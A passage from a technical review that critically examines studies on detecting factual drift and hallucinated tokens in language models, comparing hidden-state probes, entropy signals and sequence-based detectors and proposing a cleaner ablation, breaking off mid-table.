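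They also asked the model for either 400 words on one part of a person's life or 200 words on each of two parts. The single-topic texts were less accurate when pooled over the same two topics. For early life and career, 86.0% of their facts had support, against 88.3% when the model covered both topics in one answer. Each answer had the same total length, so the model seems to lose accuracy as it goes deeper into one topic. In another test, the amount of earlier text made little difference. About 92.5% of the facts in a section on a person's career had support, whether 100 or 400 words on early life came before it.

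By contrast, the newest and largest measurement found that models were more accurate early in their answers than late. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, gave more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, tasks with exactly one correct long answer, such as writing the complement of a DNA sequence by swapping A with T and C with G. A program can check every unit of such an answer, which avoids the labelling errors that affect studies of biographies. When 15% of the earlier units were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right.

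Part of that decline may come from the scoring, which compares each unit of the answer with the unit at the same position in the solution. If a model leaves out one letter of DNA, the scoring marks most of its later letters wrong, even if the model applies the rule perfectly. Average precision on the DNA task was only 37.8%, which is low for such a simple rule and suggests that models often lose their place in the sequence.

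Amit and colleagues also edited the models' DNA answers, corrupting correct letters or repairing wrong ones, and had the models regenerate a later letter. Corruption lowered accuracy more than repair raised it. The share of correct letters in the whole answer so far had roughly twice the effect of the share in the last ten letters. Length separately lowered accuracy, with 95% of the drop occurring within about 67 units.

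These edits show that earlier errors can cause later ones, although planting a wrong birth date in GPT-4o's biographies caused hardly any. The tasks differ enough to explain these different results. A corrupted DNA answer gives the model a wrong example of the rule it is supposed to follow and may also make it lose its place, whereas a wrong birth date has little bearing on which films an actor made.

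*From Architecture to Output* (2026) reports that replacing an early wrong fact with the correct one cut the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, but replacing it with a different wrong fact helped about as much. If any false statement caused later errors by marking the whole text as unreliable, as the truth co-occurrence hypothesis suggests, the second wrong fact should have led to more of them than the correct fact did. It seems more likely that the original error led to a particular set of false details. Some of the improvement may also come from having the model write the continuation again.

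Even proof that earlier errors cause later ones would not establish the drift hypothesis, because the false words already in the context could cause the later errors without any steady movement of the hidden states in between.

### Stopping early and calling a tool

If a biography is mostly true up to some point, cutting it off there should make it more accurate. Spataru and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-70B:

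| When generation stops | Facts per biography | Supported facts |
|---|---|---|
| At the length limit | 43.9 | 44.6% |
| At the true drift point | 10.0 | 81.7% |
| When the end-of-text token is among the five most probable | 14.5 | 58.0% |
| When new sentences agree less with other samples | 13.4 | 67.6% |

The second row is an upper bound, because finding the true drift point requires the fact labels. Even this ideal rule discards 58% of the correct facts. For the method in the last row, the model writes three more biographies of the same person, and the method measures how well each sentence matches them. It stops when the mismatch is 50% higher than it was for the first sentence.

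That agreement score, where higher means less agreement, had a correlation of −0.41 with accuracy across 4,516 sentences. Signals from the model's output probabilities, such as their average entropy over a sentence, had little correlation with accuracy. Individual tokens might still reveal drift, because if only one or two tokens in a false sentence have an unusual probability, averaging over the whole sentence would hide them.

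Spataru and colleagues also tried to correct the model's drift by letting it query Atlas, an external question-answering system that uses retrieved documents. With one call per biography, 43.9% of facts had support, slightly less than without the tool. Unlimited calls raised this to 54.4%, but 54 of the 500 biographies then contained no facts, and other methods were about ten points more accurate at a similar length. The model made many unnecessary queries, handled Atlas's mistakes badly and sometimes wrote about the calls themselves. These results are weak evidence that a drifting model is hard to correct, because the model rarely both received reliable answers and used them well.

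### The first false token

To see what happens within a false span, Snel and Oh used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers to summarisation, question-answering and data-to-text tasks. Annotators had marked the hallucinated spans, which included both content that conflicts with the source and content with no basis in it. Snel and Oh recomputed the output scores for every token in the answers of four models: Mistral-7B-Instruct and the Llama-2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each model had between 1,395 and 1,953 hallucinated spans, with a median length of six to eight tokens.

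For each token they calculated several signals from these scores, including the probability of the token that the model had drawn and the entropy of the distribution it came from. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

They then grouped the hallucinated tokens by position in the span and measured how well each signal separated each group from non-hallucinated tokens. For the first token, entropy and perplexity (a measure of how improbable the drawn token was) reached AUROCs close to 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens, every signal's AUROC was only slightly above 0.5.

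An invented surname shows why this can happen. Suppose a model has to name a film's director and gives four possible first fragments a probability of 25% each, so the entropy is 2 bits. It draws "Stein", then gives "berg" a probability of 98% and one alternative the remaining 2%, so the entropy falls to 0.14 bits. If the director was someone else, both fragments belong to a false name, but only the first looks uncertain, because the second is easy to predict once the first is there.

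This pattern suggests a sudden change rather than a lasting state, at least in the output. If a model entered a lasting state of uncertainty when it hallucinated, the fourth and fifth tokens of a false span should also have high entropy. Snel and Oh found the same pattern in both the first hallucinated span of an answer and later ones. A detector that labels whole spans can still do well because labels persist from one token to the next, but most of the new evidence comes at the start of the span.

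The entropy at the onset comes from the model's state before it samples the token, so it measures only the risk of an error. It would have been exactly the same if the model had happened to sample the right surname.

Snel and Oh's comparison group is also too easy. They checked that tokens in true text don't simply follow the same pattern by position, but they didn't compare false names with true ones. The first fragment of a true surname should also usually be harder to predict than the second, so some of the 0.8 may come from the kind of token rather than from its being false.

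The first tokens of some answers were also much easier to detect than those of others. Amit and colleagues likewise found token confidence unreliable at a fine scale. When they ranked the units within a single answer by confidence, many models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7, although ranking whole lines worked better.

Most importantly for the hypothesis, Snel and Oh did not measure hidden states, which they left to future work. A lasting shift in those states could coexist with confident output. After "Stein", the model will predict "berg" whether or not its states represent the name as wrong. The weak signal at later tokens is equally compatible with the neutral case discussed earlier, in which a deviation persists after one jump, and with a deviation that disappears at once.

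### Hidden states at the answer

Probes can look for such a shift directly. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested how much the choice of token matters. They let four models answer questions freely and trained linear probes to predict from a single hidden state whether the answer was correct. They paid special attention to the exact answer tokens, the ones whose alteration would change whether the answer is right, such as "Hartford" in a long reply about the capital of Connecticut. These are some of the AUROCs for two of the models:

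| State that the probe reads | Mistral-7B, trivia | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama-3-8B, trivia | Llama-3-8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The signal was already strong just after the prompt. It weakened as the response began, peaked at the answer and rose again somewhat towards the end. Orgad and colleagues found this pattern in nearly all of their models and datasets.

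The last token of the exact answer worked better than the first, whereas in Snel and Oh's study the first token of a false span stood out. These findings are compatible because entropy is high while several names are still possible, but a hidden state can only reflect whether the name fits the question once the name is complete. After "Hart", for example, the name could still become Hartford or Hartlepool. The token after the answer worked about as well as the answer's last token, so the information remains available just after the answer.

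This rise and fall shows how well a probe performs at each position, not how far the hidden state moves between positions. Orgad and colleagues trained a separate probe for each position, and each could use a different direction in the state. AUROC can therefore rise from 0.70 to 0.85 between two tokens even if the state moves no further than it does between any other two. The pattern supports the state claim and indicates which positions to examine, but it does not establish whether the onset claim is true.

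The probes also transferred poorly between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained them on one of ten datasets and tested them on the others, counting an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 in case the direction had reversed. Most AUROCs exceeded 0.5, but a simple score based on the output probabilities at the answer usually did as well or better, except between similar tasks such as two sets of factual questions. If truth has a different direction in each task, a drift detector trained on biographies may not work on legal advice.

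### Invented names in long answers

Orgad and colleagues studied answers with one fact to check. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied long texts with many names, dates and citations, which are much closer to the setting of factual drift. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, marked each entity in the models' answers as supported, unsupported or impossible to settle, and the last two groups counted as hallucinated.

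Their probe reads one hidden state h(t, l) from a layer near the top of the model and gives the token a probability

$$p_t = \sigma(w\cdot h(t,l)+b)$$

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training has to deal with the fact that most of a false span may be correct. In "born in 2002", perhaps only "02" is wrong. The loss therefore gradually shifts from scoring each token to scoring only the highest value in each span. A false span then needs one suspicious token, while every token in a true span should score low.

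Obeso and colleagues compared false entities with true ones, which avoids the easy contrast between names and function words. On long factual answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for both the entropy of the output and a more compute-intensive method that compares the meanings of several sampled answers. Training small additions to the model along with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90. On medical questions absent from training, the linear probe also reached 0.87. This is good evidence for the state claim, although topic and wording still need separate controls.

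Whether the linear probe beats entropy depends on the task. For short trivia answers by Llama-3.1-8B, entropy scored 0.94 and the probe 0.92. In long answers, entropy fell to 0.74 and the probe to 0.85. Writing a long text involves many choices unrelated to truth, such as which film to mention next, and these probably raise the entropy at correct names too.

The labels limit what we can conclude from small differences. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. In a separate test, the pipeline found 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged entities. Counting unsettled cases as hallucinations may also teach a probe to recognise obscure names, since web searches more often fail to confirm obscure names. The method can also miss errors in which every name is real but the relation between them is false, as when a biography credits an actor with someone else's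 film.

The detector still raises many false alarms. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of true entities, the best version caught 72% of the false ones in Llama-3.3-70B's long answers. In an answer with 45 true entities and 5 false ones, it would flag about four of each.

Because the probe is linear, a sudden rise in its score at an invented name means that the hidden state has moved along one direction. The scores after the name are harder to interpret. Early in training, the loss treats every token outside an annotated entity as harmless, including those right after a false name. The probe learns to return to a low score there, even if the hidden states retain a trace of the error, so its short spikes are poor evidence that the model's own deviation is short.

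The signal also doesn't seem to depend on the model having made the error itself. When Obeso and colleagues tested the probes on text written by other models, the AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for the probed model's own text. For example, Llama's hidden states still distinguish a false name that Mistral generated. A model's states thus carry information about names that conflict with what it has learned or are unfamiliar to it, whoever wrote them. This is useful for detection, but it suggests that most of the signal comes from reading the text and relatively little from anything specific to the moment when a model drifts.

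### The drug-name swing

*Visualizing Confabulation Detection in Long LLM Responses by Watching Transition Vectors Change*, the George Washington University blog post, describes an informal experiment that looked at token-to-token movement more directly. It used 20 clinical notes and an AI system's feedback on each. The author edited every piece of feedback to recommend Benadryl, which none of the original feedback had prescribed, and tracked how close the transition vectors were to "True".

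The values appeared to swing away from "True" between the word before the drug name and the name itself. But when the author plotted a longer stretch of each response, the average no longer showed the expected drop at the wrong drug. The author concluded that the first pattern was "not actually real" and that closeness to "True" cannot by itself detect a one-word error.

Even a real drop would have been hard to interpret. All 20 texts used the same inserted sentence with the same wrong word, Benadryl, so any change might have come from those particular words rather than from the error. The model was also reading teacher-forced text, with the drug inserted by hand, rather than generating the error itself. A better comparison would put Benadryl into the same sentence for patients who need it and for patients who don't. The longer plot is still a useful warning, because almost any two neighbouring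 tokens will differ on almost any measure, and a two-point graph makes an ordinary difference look meaningful.

### Risk before the answer begins

Orgad and colleagues found a strong signal at the end of the question, so a detector that reads an answer's hidden states may be picking up how hard the question was. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how well question difficulty alone can predict whether an answer will be correct. Despite its name, the method does not measure factual drift. A small network reads the hidden states of the question's tokens at one middle layer and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. GPT-4o supplied the labels by comparing one generated answer per question with a reference answer.

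For Qwen2.5-7B, the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.87 on trivia and 0.83 on questions that people had typed into Google. Adding the hidden states of the answer raised these to 0.94 and 0.88. Across three models and four datasets, the answer added between 0.01 and 0.07. Bhatnagar and colleagues report the best layer for each combination, which somewhat inflates the absolute figures, but most of the available signal was present before the first word of the answer.

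Such a signal can produce a high AUROC without any information about what happens during the answer. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with a 10% chance of error, and half are hard, with a 90% chance. A detector gives every answer to a hard question the same high score and every answer to an easy question the same low score. If we draw one wrong and one right answer at random, the wrong one comes from a hard question and the right one from an easy question 81% of the time. In another 18% of cases, both come from the same kind of question, so their scores tie, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Yet the detector can do no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same question, because it gives them all the same score.

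A question-only detector estimates q(0), the probability before the first token that the finished text will be correct. Factual drift occurs later, as the text is written. The detector's score is fixed before the answer starts, so it cannot change at the onset token or distinguish an answer that goes wrong from another answer to the same question that doesn't. For example, a model may have a high risk of error when writing a biography of an obscure person and still write a correct one.

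Bhatnagar and colleagues also tested how the prediction improves during an answer, using multiple-choice questions that require several steps of reasoning. The AUROC rose steadily, by 4.9 points between the first 5% of the answer's tokens and the whole answer. Individual answers may still go wrong abruptly, because the average over many answers will rise smoothly if each has one decisive token and these tokens fall at different places. The detector had trained only on complete answers, so its weaker early predictions may partly reflect its unfamiliarity with incomplete ones.

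According to the paper, the method cannot detect errors caused by false training data or mistakes in reasoning. The second limitation matters for drift because a model can interpret a question correctly and still make a mistake halfway through the answer.

A test has to compare different answers to the same question to rule out the effect of the question's difficulty. In a further experiment, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one their probe scored as most likely to be correct. This improved accuracy over taking the model's most frequent answer. The gain reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, mainly those where the model had no clear preference for the right answer, and was minimal where the model was already mostly right. Since all 30 answers share a question, its difficulty cannot explain the selection, and the states at the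 answer must carry information about that particular answer. But the answers also contain different words, and the results of Obeso and colleagues suggest that another model might rank the same 30 answers nearly as well just by reading them.

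## Detectors that read the sequence of tokens

The probes described so far mostly score a text from one hidden state at a time. Other detectors read many tokens in order, so they could in principle detect the token transitions the hypothesis concerns. But a better score than the probes' doesn't show that they do, because a detector that reads more tokens has more evidence regardless of their order.

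### A continuous path through the hidden states

*HD-NDEs* treats the hidden states of a text as points on a continuous path. It takes the last layer's hidden state for each token and reduces it to 1,024 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. It then fits a differential equation whose solution, z(t), is a running summary of the text. A simple classifier turns this summary into a probability that the whole statement is false.

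The paper tries three kinds of equation. In the ordinary version (ODE), the method computes a starting point z(0) from the hidden states, and a neural network f then determines how the summary changes, with dz/dt = f(t, z). The stochastic version (SDE) adds random noise. In the controlled version (CDE), the summary responds to the text as it comes in. The method draws a smooth curve through the reduced states y(0), y(1), y(2) and so on, and movement along that curve drives the summary. Over one token, this is approximately

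$$z(t+1) \approx z(t) + f(t,z(t))\,[\,y(t+1)-y(t)\,]$$

The difference in brackets is a token transition in reduced form, so this equation is very close to the hypothesis. The function f produces a matrix of weights. If those weights were constant, the intermediate states would cancel in the sum, leaving only y(n) − y(0), the last state minus the first. The detector can detect an error in the middle of a sentence only because the weights vary.

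The middle of the sequence matters because a classifier that reads only the last token's state relies on the model carrying information about the error forward to that token. Next-token prediction may not require this. After "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example, the model mainly has to predict a full stop, as it would after the true version.

To test this, the paper used GPT-4o to write factual opposites of existing statements with only small changes of wording. The statements covered companies, scientific facts, cities and inventions, with 500 to 560 in each set. Averaging the paper's results over these four topics and six language models gives:

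| Detector | What it reads | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Last token's state | 0.618 |
| Probe@Exact | State at a key token | 0.630 |
| MIND | Average of all states, plus the last | 0.633 |
| HD-NDEs, ODE | Summary from an ordinary equation | 0.703 |
| HD-NDEs, CDE | Summary driven by token transitions | 0.759 |
| HD-NDEs, SDE | Summary from a stochastic equation | 0.760 |

The CDE's 14-point lead over the last-token classifier is not clear support for the hypothesis, because a detector can apparently get the same gain without taking in the transitions one by one. The SDE does just as well as the CDE, although as the paper writes the equations, it receives no hidden states after its starting point. That starting point presumably summarises much of the statement already, since many of the true and false statements would open with the same words and could not be told apart by those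 words alone.

Another possible explanation is that many of the false statements contain a negation. The paper's example of a false statement, the one about the earth and the sun, was made by negating a true one. If GPT-4o often did this, a detector that reads every token could learn to look for negation, which would be harder for a detector that reads only the last token. The same shortcut would work on a new topic, so it could also explain why the SDE, trained on three of the topics with Vicuna-13B, reached 0.843 on inventions, against 0.654 for the last-token classifier.

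On four question-answering datasets, the advantage was much smaller, and the best older classifiers came within 6 points of HD-NDEs. With Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA, the last-token classifier scored 0.875 and the CDE 0.867. The right and wrong answers in these datasets were deliberately chosen to have very different wording, and the last token's state already separated them well. All the text in these tests was teacher-forced, and each label applied to a whole statement or answer, so the results give little evidence about where a text goes wrong.

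### Labelling each word from outside signals

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* labels individual words instead. It uses RAGTruth, the collection of annotated answers that Snel and Oh also used. For each word, the detector receives 33 features:

- Twenty describe the text, such as whether the word appears in the source document and how many recent words do not.
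- Seven come from DeBERTa, a model that estimates whether the source supports or contradicts the sentence.
- Six come from TinyLlama, a small language model, and mostly measure how predictable the word is.

Some features are first differences, such as the word-to-word change in the share of words that are new. The detector is a BiGRU, a recurrent network that keeps a running summary of the sequence in each direction and combines the two at every word.

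No single feature scored above 0.641. The best was a measure of how far the source fails to support the sentence, while TinyLlama's entropy was barely better than guessing at 0.551. Several detectors then received all 33 features:

| Detector | What it can use | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | One word's features | 0.730 |
| Feed-forward network | One word's features, combined non-linearly | 0.765 |
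| BiGRU on shuffled words | All the words, without their order | 0.791 |
| Forward-only GRU | The word and those before it, in order | 0.802 |
| Backward-only GRU | The word and those after it, in order | 0.817 |
| BiGRU | All the words, in order | 0.840 |

The BiGRU beats logistic regression by 11 points. Both receive the same first differences, so those inputs cannot explain the gain. The feed-forward network has about as many parameters as the BiGRU, which suggests that size isn't the main reason either. The shuffled version permutes the words of each text together with their features and labels, in both training and testing. Restoring the order adds 4.9 points, the largest single part of the gain.

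This is good evidence that order helps a detector find hallucinated words. But shuffling destroys every kind of order at once, including the runs that false words come in.

### What persistent labels explain

In RAGTruth, a word that follows a hallucinated word is itself hallucinated 90.2% of the time. After a word that isn't hallucinated, the figure is only 0.6%. If labels depend only on the label before them, these two probabilities imply that about 5.8% of words are hallucinated. With H₂ for the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, as in the earlier calculation of what a model gains by inferring truth, the uncertainty about a word's label is

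$$H_2(0.058) = 0.318 \text{ bits}$$

Once the previous label is known, the average uncertainty falls to

$$0.942\,H_2(0.006) + 0.058\,H_2(0.098) = 0.077 \text{ bits}$$

Knowing the true label of the previous word therefore removes 76% of the uncertainty (1 − 0.077/0.318), but a real detector has to estimate that label.

This kind of predictability doesn't help find an onset. A rule that copies the true label of the previous word would be right for 98.9% of words but would miss every onset, because the word before an onset is by definition not hallucinated. About two-thirds of the remaining uncertainty (0.050 of the 0.077 bits) concerns whether a hallucinated span is about to start.

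A detector can also gain a lot from reading several words together simply because false spans persist, even if nothing distinctive happens between one word and the next. Suppose each word gives a noisy score that tends to be higher inside a false span, and that a single score has an AUROC of 0.73. If the noise is independent, averaging the scores of three words from the same span raises the AUROC to 0.86. This gain comes from having three scores instead of one, not from changes between them. Shuffling the text would remove it by mixing true and false words, just as it would remove a gain from real transitions.

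A recurrent network can carry the clear signal that Snel and Oh found at the first token forward through the span, so the strongest evidence could also come from a single word. Some of the persistence may come from the annotation, because annotators marked phrases rather than single words.

The BiGRU found only 30% of error onsets to within three words, and 83% of the onsets it reported were false alarms. This suggests that its advantage did not come mainly from recognising transitions into error. Logistic regression found 52% of onsets, with 90% false alarms. A convolutional network, which reads only nearby words, found as many as logistic regression with somewhat fewer false alarms. It had the best balance of the three between finding onsets and avoiding false alarms, although it was worse than the BiGRU at labelling words.

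### Evidence that arrives after the error

A bidirectional detector reads what comes after a word before it labels that word. If a biography gives Harrison Ford's birth year as 1943 and then states an age that conflicts with the source, the later sentence can help the detector flag the year. This is useful for checking a finished text, but it doesn't show that drift can be detected as it happens. On RAGTruth, reading backwards worked better than reading forwards. The paper's explanation is that the features already include running averages of the past, so the later words add more new information.

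The effect is visible in the words just before a false span, which are all still supported. The backward-only network had already read the span, so it gave these words a higher average hallucination probability than the forward-only network did (0.49 versus 0.42).

The forward-only network scored 3.7 points higher than the feed-forward network. Even that overstates what a detector could gain during generation, because some features depend on later text. Each word's support score is based on the complete sentence, and calculating its relative position requires the length of the finished answer.

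The paper also ran a smaller test on hidden states, which bears more directly on the hypothesis. It took the states of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B at four layers, with each model reading its own answers:

| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one token's hidden states | 0.543 | 0.574 |
| BiGRU on the sequence of hidden states | 0.637 | 0.631 |
| BiGRU on the 33 outside features | 0.770 | 0.833 |

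Reading the sequence added 6 to 9 points, so the hidden states seem to contain information a sequence model can use. But the BiGRU also combines its inputs non-linearly and can exploit persistent labels, and this test didn't include a shuffled version to separate these effects.

The paper concludes from the low scores that the generating model's states do not reliably encode hallucination. This seems too strong, because Obeso and colleagues' linear probe succeeded on names and dates. RAGTruth's labels, by contrast, cover every word in a span, including function words, and depend on whether a document supports the content. A linear probe that reads 16,384 numbers per word can also overfit. However, even the best linear probe across all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B reached only 0.527 on a smaller test set.

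### Reading only the critical tokens

If most words have little to do with whether an answer is true, a detector may do better by ignoring them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAFaCT*, built a detector on this idea, which works as follows:

1. A small classifier learns to predict from the last token's middle-layer state whether the answer is factual.
2. An attribution method called DeepLIFT traces that prediction back to the tokens of the answer. It compares the actual output with the output for a blank input and divides the difference among the tokens.
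3. The detector keeps the highest-scoring tokens until their normalised scores add up to 80%.
4. A BiGRU reads the hidden states of these tokens in their original order, along with how far each one is from the previous token kept.
5. The detector compares the result with factual and hallucinated examples from training and chooses the closer group.

For most of the tests, the model under study generated the answers and each label applied to a whole answer. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, an answer counted as factual only if its final number was right. Wang and colleagues report these AUROCs for Llama-2-7B:

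| What the detector reads | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.846 | 0.821 |
| All tokens | 0.820 | 0.835 |
| Selected tokens, averaged without order | 0.857 | 0.852 |
| Selected tokens, forward only | 0.869 | 0.858 |
| Selected tokens, both directions | 0.882 | 0.871 |

Using only selected tokens improved the result by 3.6 to 6.3 points over using all of them. Reading the selected tokens in order, both forwards and backwards, added 1.9 to 2.5 points over averaging them, while reading them only forwards added about 1 point. The small gains from reading in order may come partly from replacing a simple network with a recurrent one.

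The selection also removes some of the token transitions. If it keeps "1943" but drops the comma before it, the BiGRU receives only one of the two states needed to compute the change from the comma to the year. A detector that depended on such changes should do worse when some are missing, yet this one improved. The improvement fits better with the claim that individual states carry information about truth than with the claim that transitions add something.

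Wang and colleagues also tested PoLLMgraph, a method by Zhu, Chen and colleagues that explicitly models transitions between hidden states. On Llama-2-7B, it averaged 0.800 over five question-answering datasets. MIND, which combines the average of all the states with the last one, reached 0.832, and LAFaCT reached 0.863. Modeling transitions therefore doesn't necessarily work better than using an average that ignores order.

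The test closest to factual drift used biographies written by GPT-3, in which people had labelled each sentence for accuracy. The hidden states came from running Llama-2-7B on these texts. The advantage of selection and sequence reading nearly disappeared in this test. For finding inaccurate sentences, LAFaCT scored 0.905 and MIND 0.899, measured this time by the area under the precision-recall curve. MIND was slightly better at identifying accurate sentences.

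In one case, LAFaCT missed a single error in an otherwise correct answer, the kind of error a drift detector needs to catch. In a maths problem, Sean buys three sodas at $1 each, two soups that each cost as much as the three sodas together, and a sandwich that costs three times as much as a soup. The model correctly calculates $3 for the sodas and $6 for the soups, but then multiplies the $6 by three and gets $18 for the sandwich instead of $9. LAFaCT gave the tokens of this last calculation high scores but still classified the answer as factual. Wang and colleagues suspect that the many correct steps diluted the signal.

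### Scores from changes within each token

Bu, Zou and colleagues, in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, use "hidden-state dynamics" for changes across the layers of a single token. They calculate how similar the state at each layer is to the token's final state:

$$s(t,l) = \cos\big(h(t,l),\,h(t,L)\big)$$

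They then find the layer τ at which this curve bends most sharply. Their stability score is 1 minus the variance of the similarities up to τ, and their convergence score is the average rise per layer after τ. High values of both are supposed to mean that the model is confident.

The convergence score is simpler than it looks. The rises between neighbouring layers add up to the total rise, and the last layer's similarity to itself is 1, so the score equals

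$$\frac{1-s(t,\tau)}{L-\tau}$$

In a model with 32 layers and a bend at layer 20, a similarity of 0.6 at the bend gives a score of 0.033, while a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.008. The token that is closer to its final state at the bend gets the lower confidence score. This seems to conflict with the observation behind the method, that confident predictions settle early.

Bu and colleagues score a whole answer by adding up its token scores, using weights from one of the model's attention heads. Reordering the scores along with their weights wouldn't change the sum, and no step compares one token's state with the next. The method therefore doesn't test the hypothesis about token transitions, however well it works.

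It does seem to work well on the models' own answers, which Bu and colleagues marked correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference answers. It reached an AUROC of 0.837 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.751.

An ablation makes this success harder to explain. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on conversational questions, the stability score alone had an AUROC of 0.511 and the convergence score 0.474, both close to chance, yet together they reached 0.767. Two weak scores can do this if their errors cancel, and Bu and colleagues describe them as complementary, but such a large jump needs independent confirmation.

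### Locating the first wrong step

In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) try to locate the first error in a chain of reasoning. They divide the text into steps, such as sentences or phrases, and average the hidden states of each step's tokens at one layer. They therefore measure changes between steps rather than between tokens. In a 30-token step, a shift in only the last token's hidden state moves the average by one-thirtieth of that shift.

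Their idea is that correct reasoning moves in a regular way through the space of hidden states, and that the first error causes an abrupt departure. To measure this, they build a model called the teacher. It centres each text on the average of its correct steps and keeps a few directions that separate first errors from correct steps. From the resulting positions z(t), it calculates features that include

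$$\text{velocity} = \lVert z(t)-z(t-1)\rVert, \qquad \text{acceleration} = \lVert z(t)-2z(t-1)+z(t-2)\rVert$$

If four steps have positions 0, 1, 2 and 6 along one direction, the velocities between them are 1, 1 and 4. The acceleration is 0 at the third step and 3 at the fourth, so the fourth step is the likely error. Other features describe the position and sharp changes of direction. A small network combines all the features into a probability that the step is wrong.

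The teacher needs labels showing which steps are correct, so it can't check a new, unlabeled text. Alvarez and Baheri therefore train a student, a bidirectional recurrent network, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities from the hidden states alone. The student processes the whole text and marks the first step with a probability of at least 0.5 as the first error. If no step reaches 0.5, it reports no error.

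They also prove a lower bound on the chance that a rule of this kind finds exactly the right step. If the first error comes at step τ, the bound has the form

$$P(\text{correct location}) \ge 1-\alpha-\beta-(\tau-1)\,q$$

Here α is the chance that the scores are estimated too poorly, β is the chance that the error doesn't stand out enough, and q is the upper limit on the chance of a false alarm at each correct step. With α = β = 0.05 and q = 0.01, the bound is 80% for an error at step 11. For an error at position 101, the bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. A token-by-token detector would need a far lower rate of false alarms.

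The theorem assumes that the first error usually stands out from the correct steps before it, which an experiment has to establish. Alvarez and Baheri acknowledge this and add that no detector of this kind can be guaranteed to find an error whose hidden states look like those of correct reasoning.

They report that the teacher and the student beat detectors based on entropy, probes and attention on four benchmarks when training and test data came from the same source. On other datasets and language models, the teacher remained accurate but the student's performance collapsed. They conclude that a geometric signal exists but is hard to recover without labels.

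The teacher's success may have a less interesting cause. Suppose the hidden states were pure noise and a text had c correct steps. Those steps determine the centre, so they lie closer to it on average than the wrong steps do. The expected squared distance of a wrong step, relative to that of a correct one, is

$$\frac{1+1/c}{1-1/c} = \frac{c+1}{c-1}$$

With two correct steps the ratio is 3, and with five it is 1.5. The teacher would therefore appear to have some skill at detecting errors even if the states contained no information about them. This advantage would also carry over to any dataset or language model, but the student would lack it because it has no labels to find the centre with. A test with randomly reassigned labels would show how much of the teacher's accuracy comes from this effect.

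Alvarez and Baheri also label every step after the first error as wrong, even if it looks plausible, because it builds on a mistake. So within a single text, every wrong step comes after every correct one, and a detector could rank them perfectly using only the step number. The comparison needs a baseline that uses position alone, especially since later steps will also tend to differ from earlier ones in topic and wording.

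### The ablation that would isolate token transitions

A test of transitions must ensure that a detector doesn't score better merely because neighboring tokens tend to share a label, or because it sees later words or has more inputs. The test could score only tokens that follow a true token, so that a detector gains nothing by repeating the previous label. These tokens are either onsets, where an error begins, or true tokens where one could have begun. The two groups should be matched for kind of token and position.

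The clean test proposed earlier for the added-information claim could then use three detectors instead of two. All would have the current token's state and the other shared inputs, and none would read any later token. They would differ only in one extra hidden state:

| Extra hidden state | What it could add |
|---|---|
| A copy of the current token's state | Nothing |
| The state of a random earlier token in the same text | The text's topic and style |
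| The state of the previous token | Topic, style and the token transition |

If a detector did better with the previous token's state than with a random earlier one during live generation, the advantage would have to come from something specific to neighbouring tokens. A fourth detector could test whether subtraction makes the signal easier to learn by taking the difference between the two neighbouring states as input instead of the states themselves.

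None of the five papers ran this ablation. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion* came closest. It shuffled the order, tested each direction separately and measured onsets, but only with outside features. Its test on hidden states compared only a linear probe with a BiGRU. Wang and colleagues compared ordered and averaged states, but they used labels for whole answers and left gaps between the tokens. *HD-NDEs* compared three equations without shuffling the states. The methods of Bu and colleagues and of Alvarez and Baheri could not have isolated token transitions, because one measures changes across layers and the other measures changes between whole steps.

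## Changes from layer to layer within a token

Most papers on the "dynamics" or "trajectories" of hidden states measure changes in depth, from one layer to the next, because this is how a transformer does its work. Each layer adds something to the state it receives:

$$h(t,l+1) = h(t,l) + a(t,l) + m(t,l)$$

Here a is the output of the attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m is the output of a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and can retrieve facts stored in the model's weights. A layer transition is therefore exactly what one layer adds. A token transition doesn't correspond to any step of the computation, because the model builds the column for "1943" from that token's own input embedding, not by adding to the column for the comma.

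Layer transitions are also convenient because the token is the same at both ends, so the difference doesn't include a change of word. Every answer passes through the same number of layers, so averaging over tokens gives a list of numbers of the same length for a five-word answer as for a 500-word one. But averaging removes information about where in the text a change occurred, and factual drift occurs at a particular place.

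### How layer transitions relate to token transitions

Suppose a hidden state is a single number. At layers 0 and 1, the comma in Ford's biography has the values 0 and 2, and the year has the values 5 and 9:

| | "," | "1943" | Token transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
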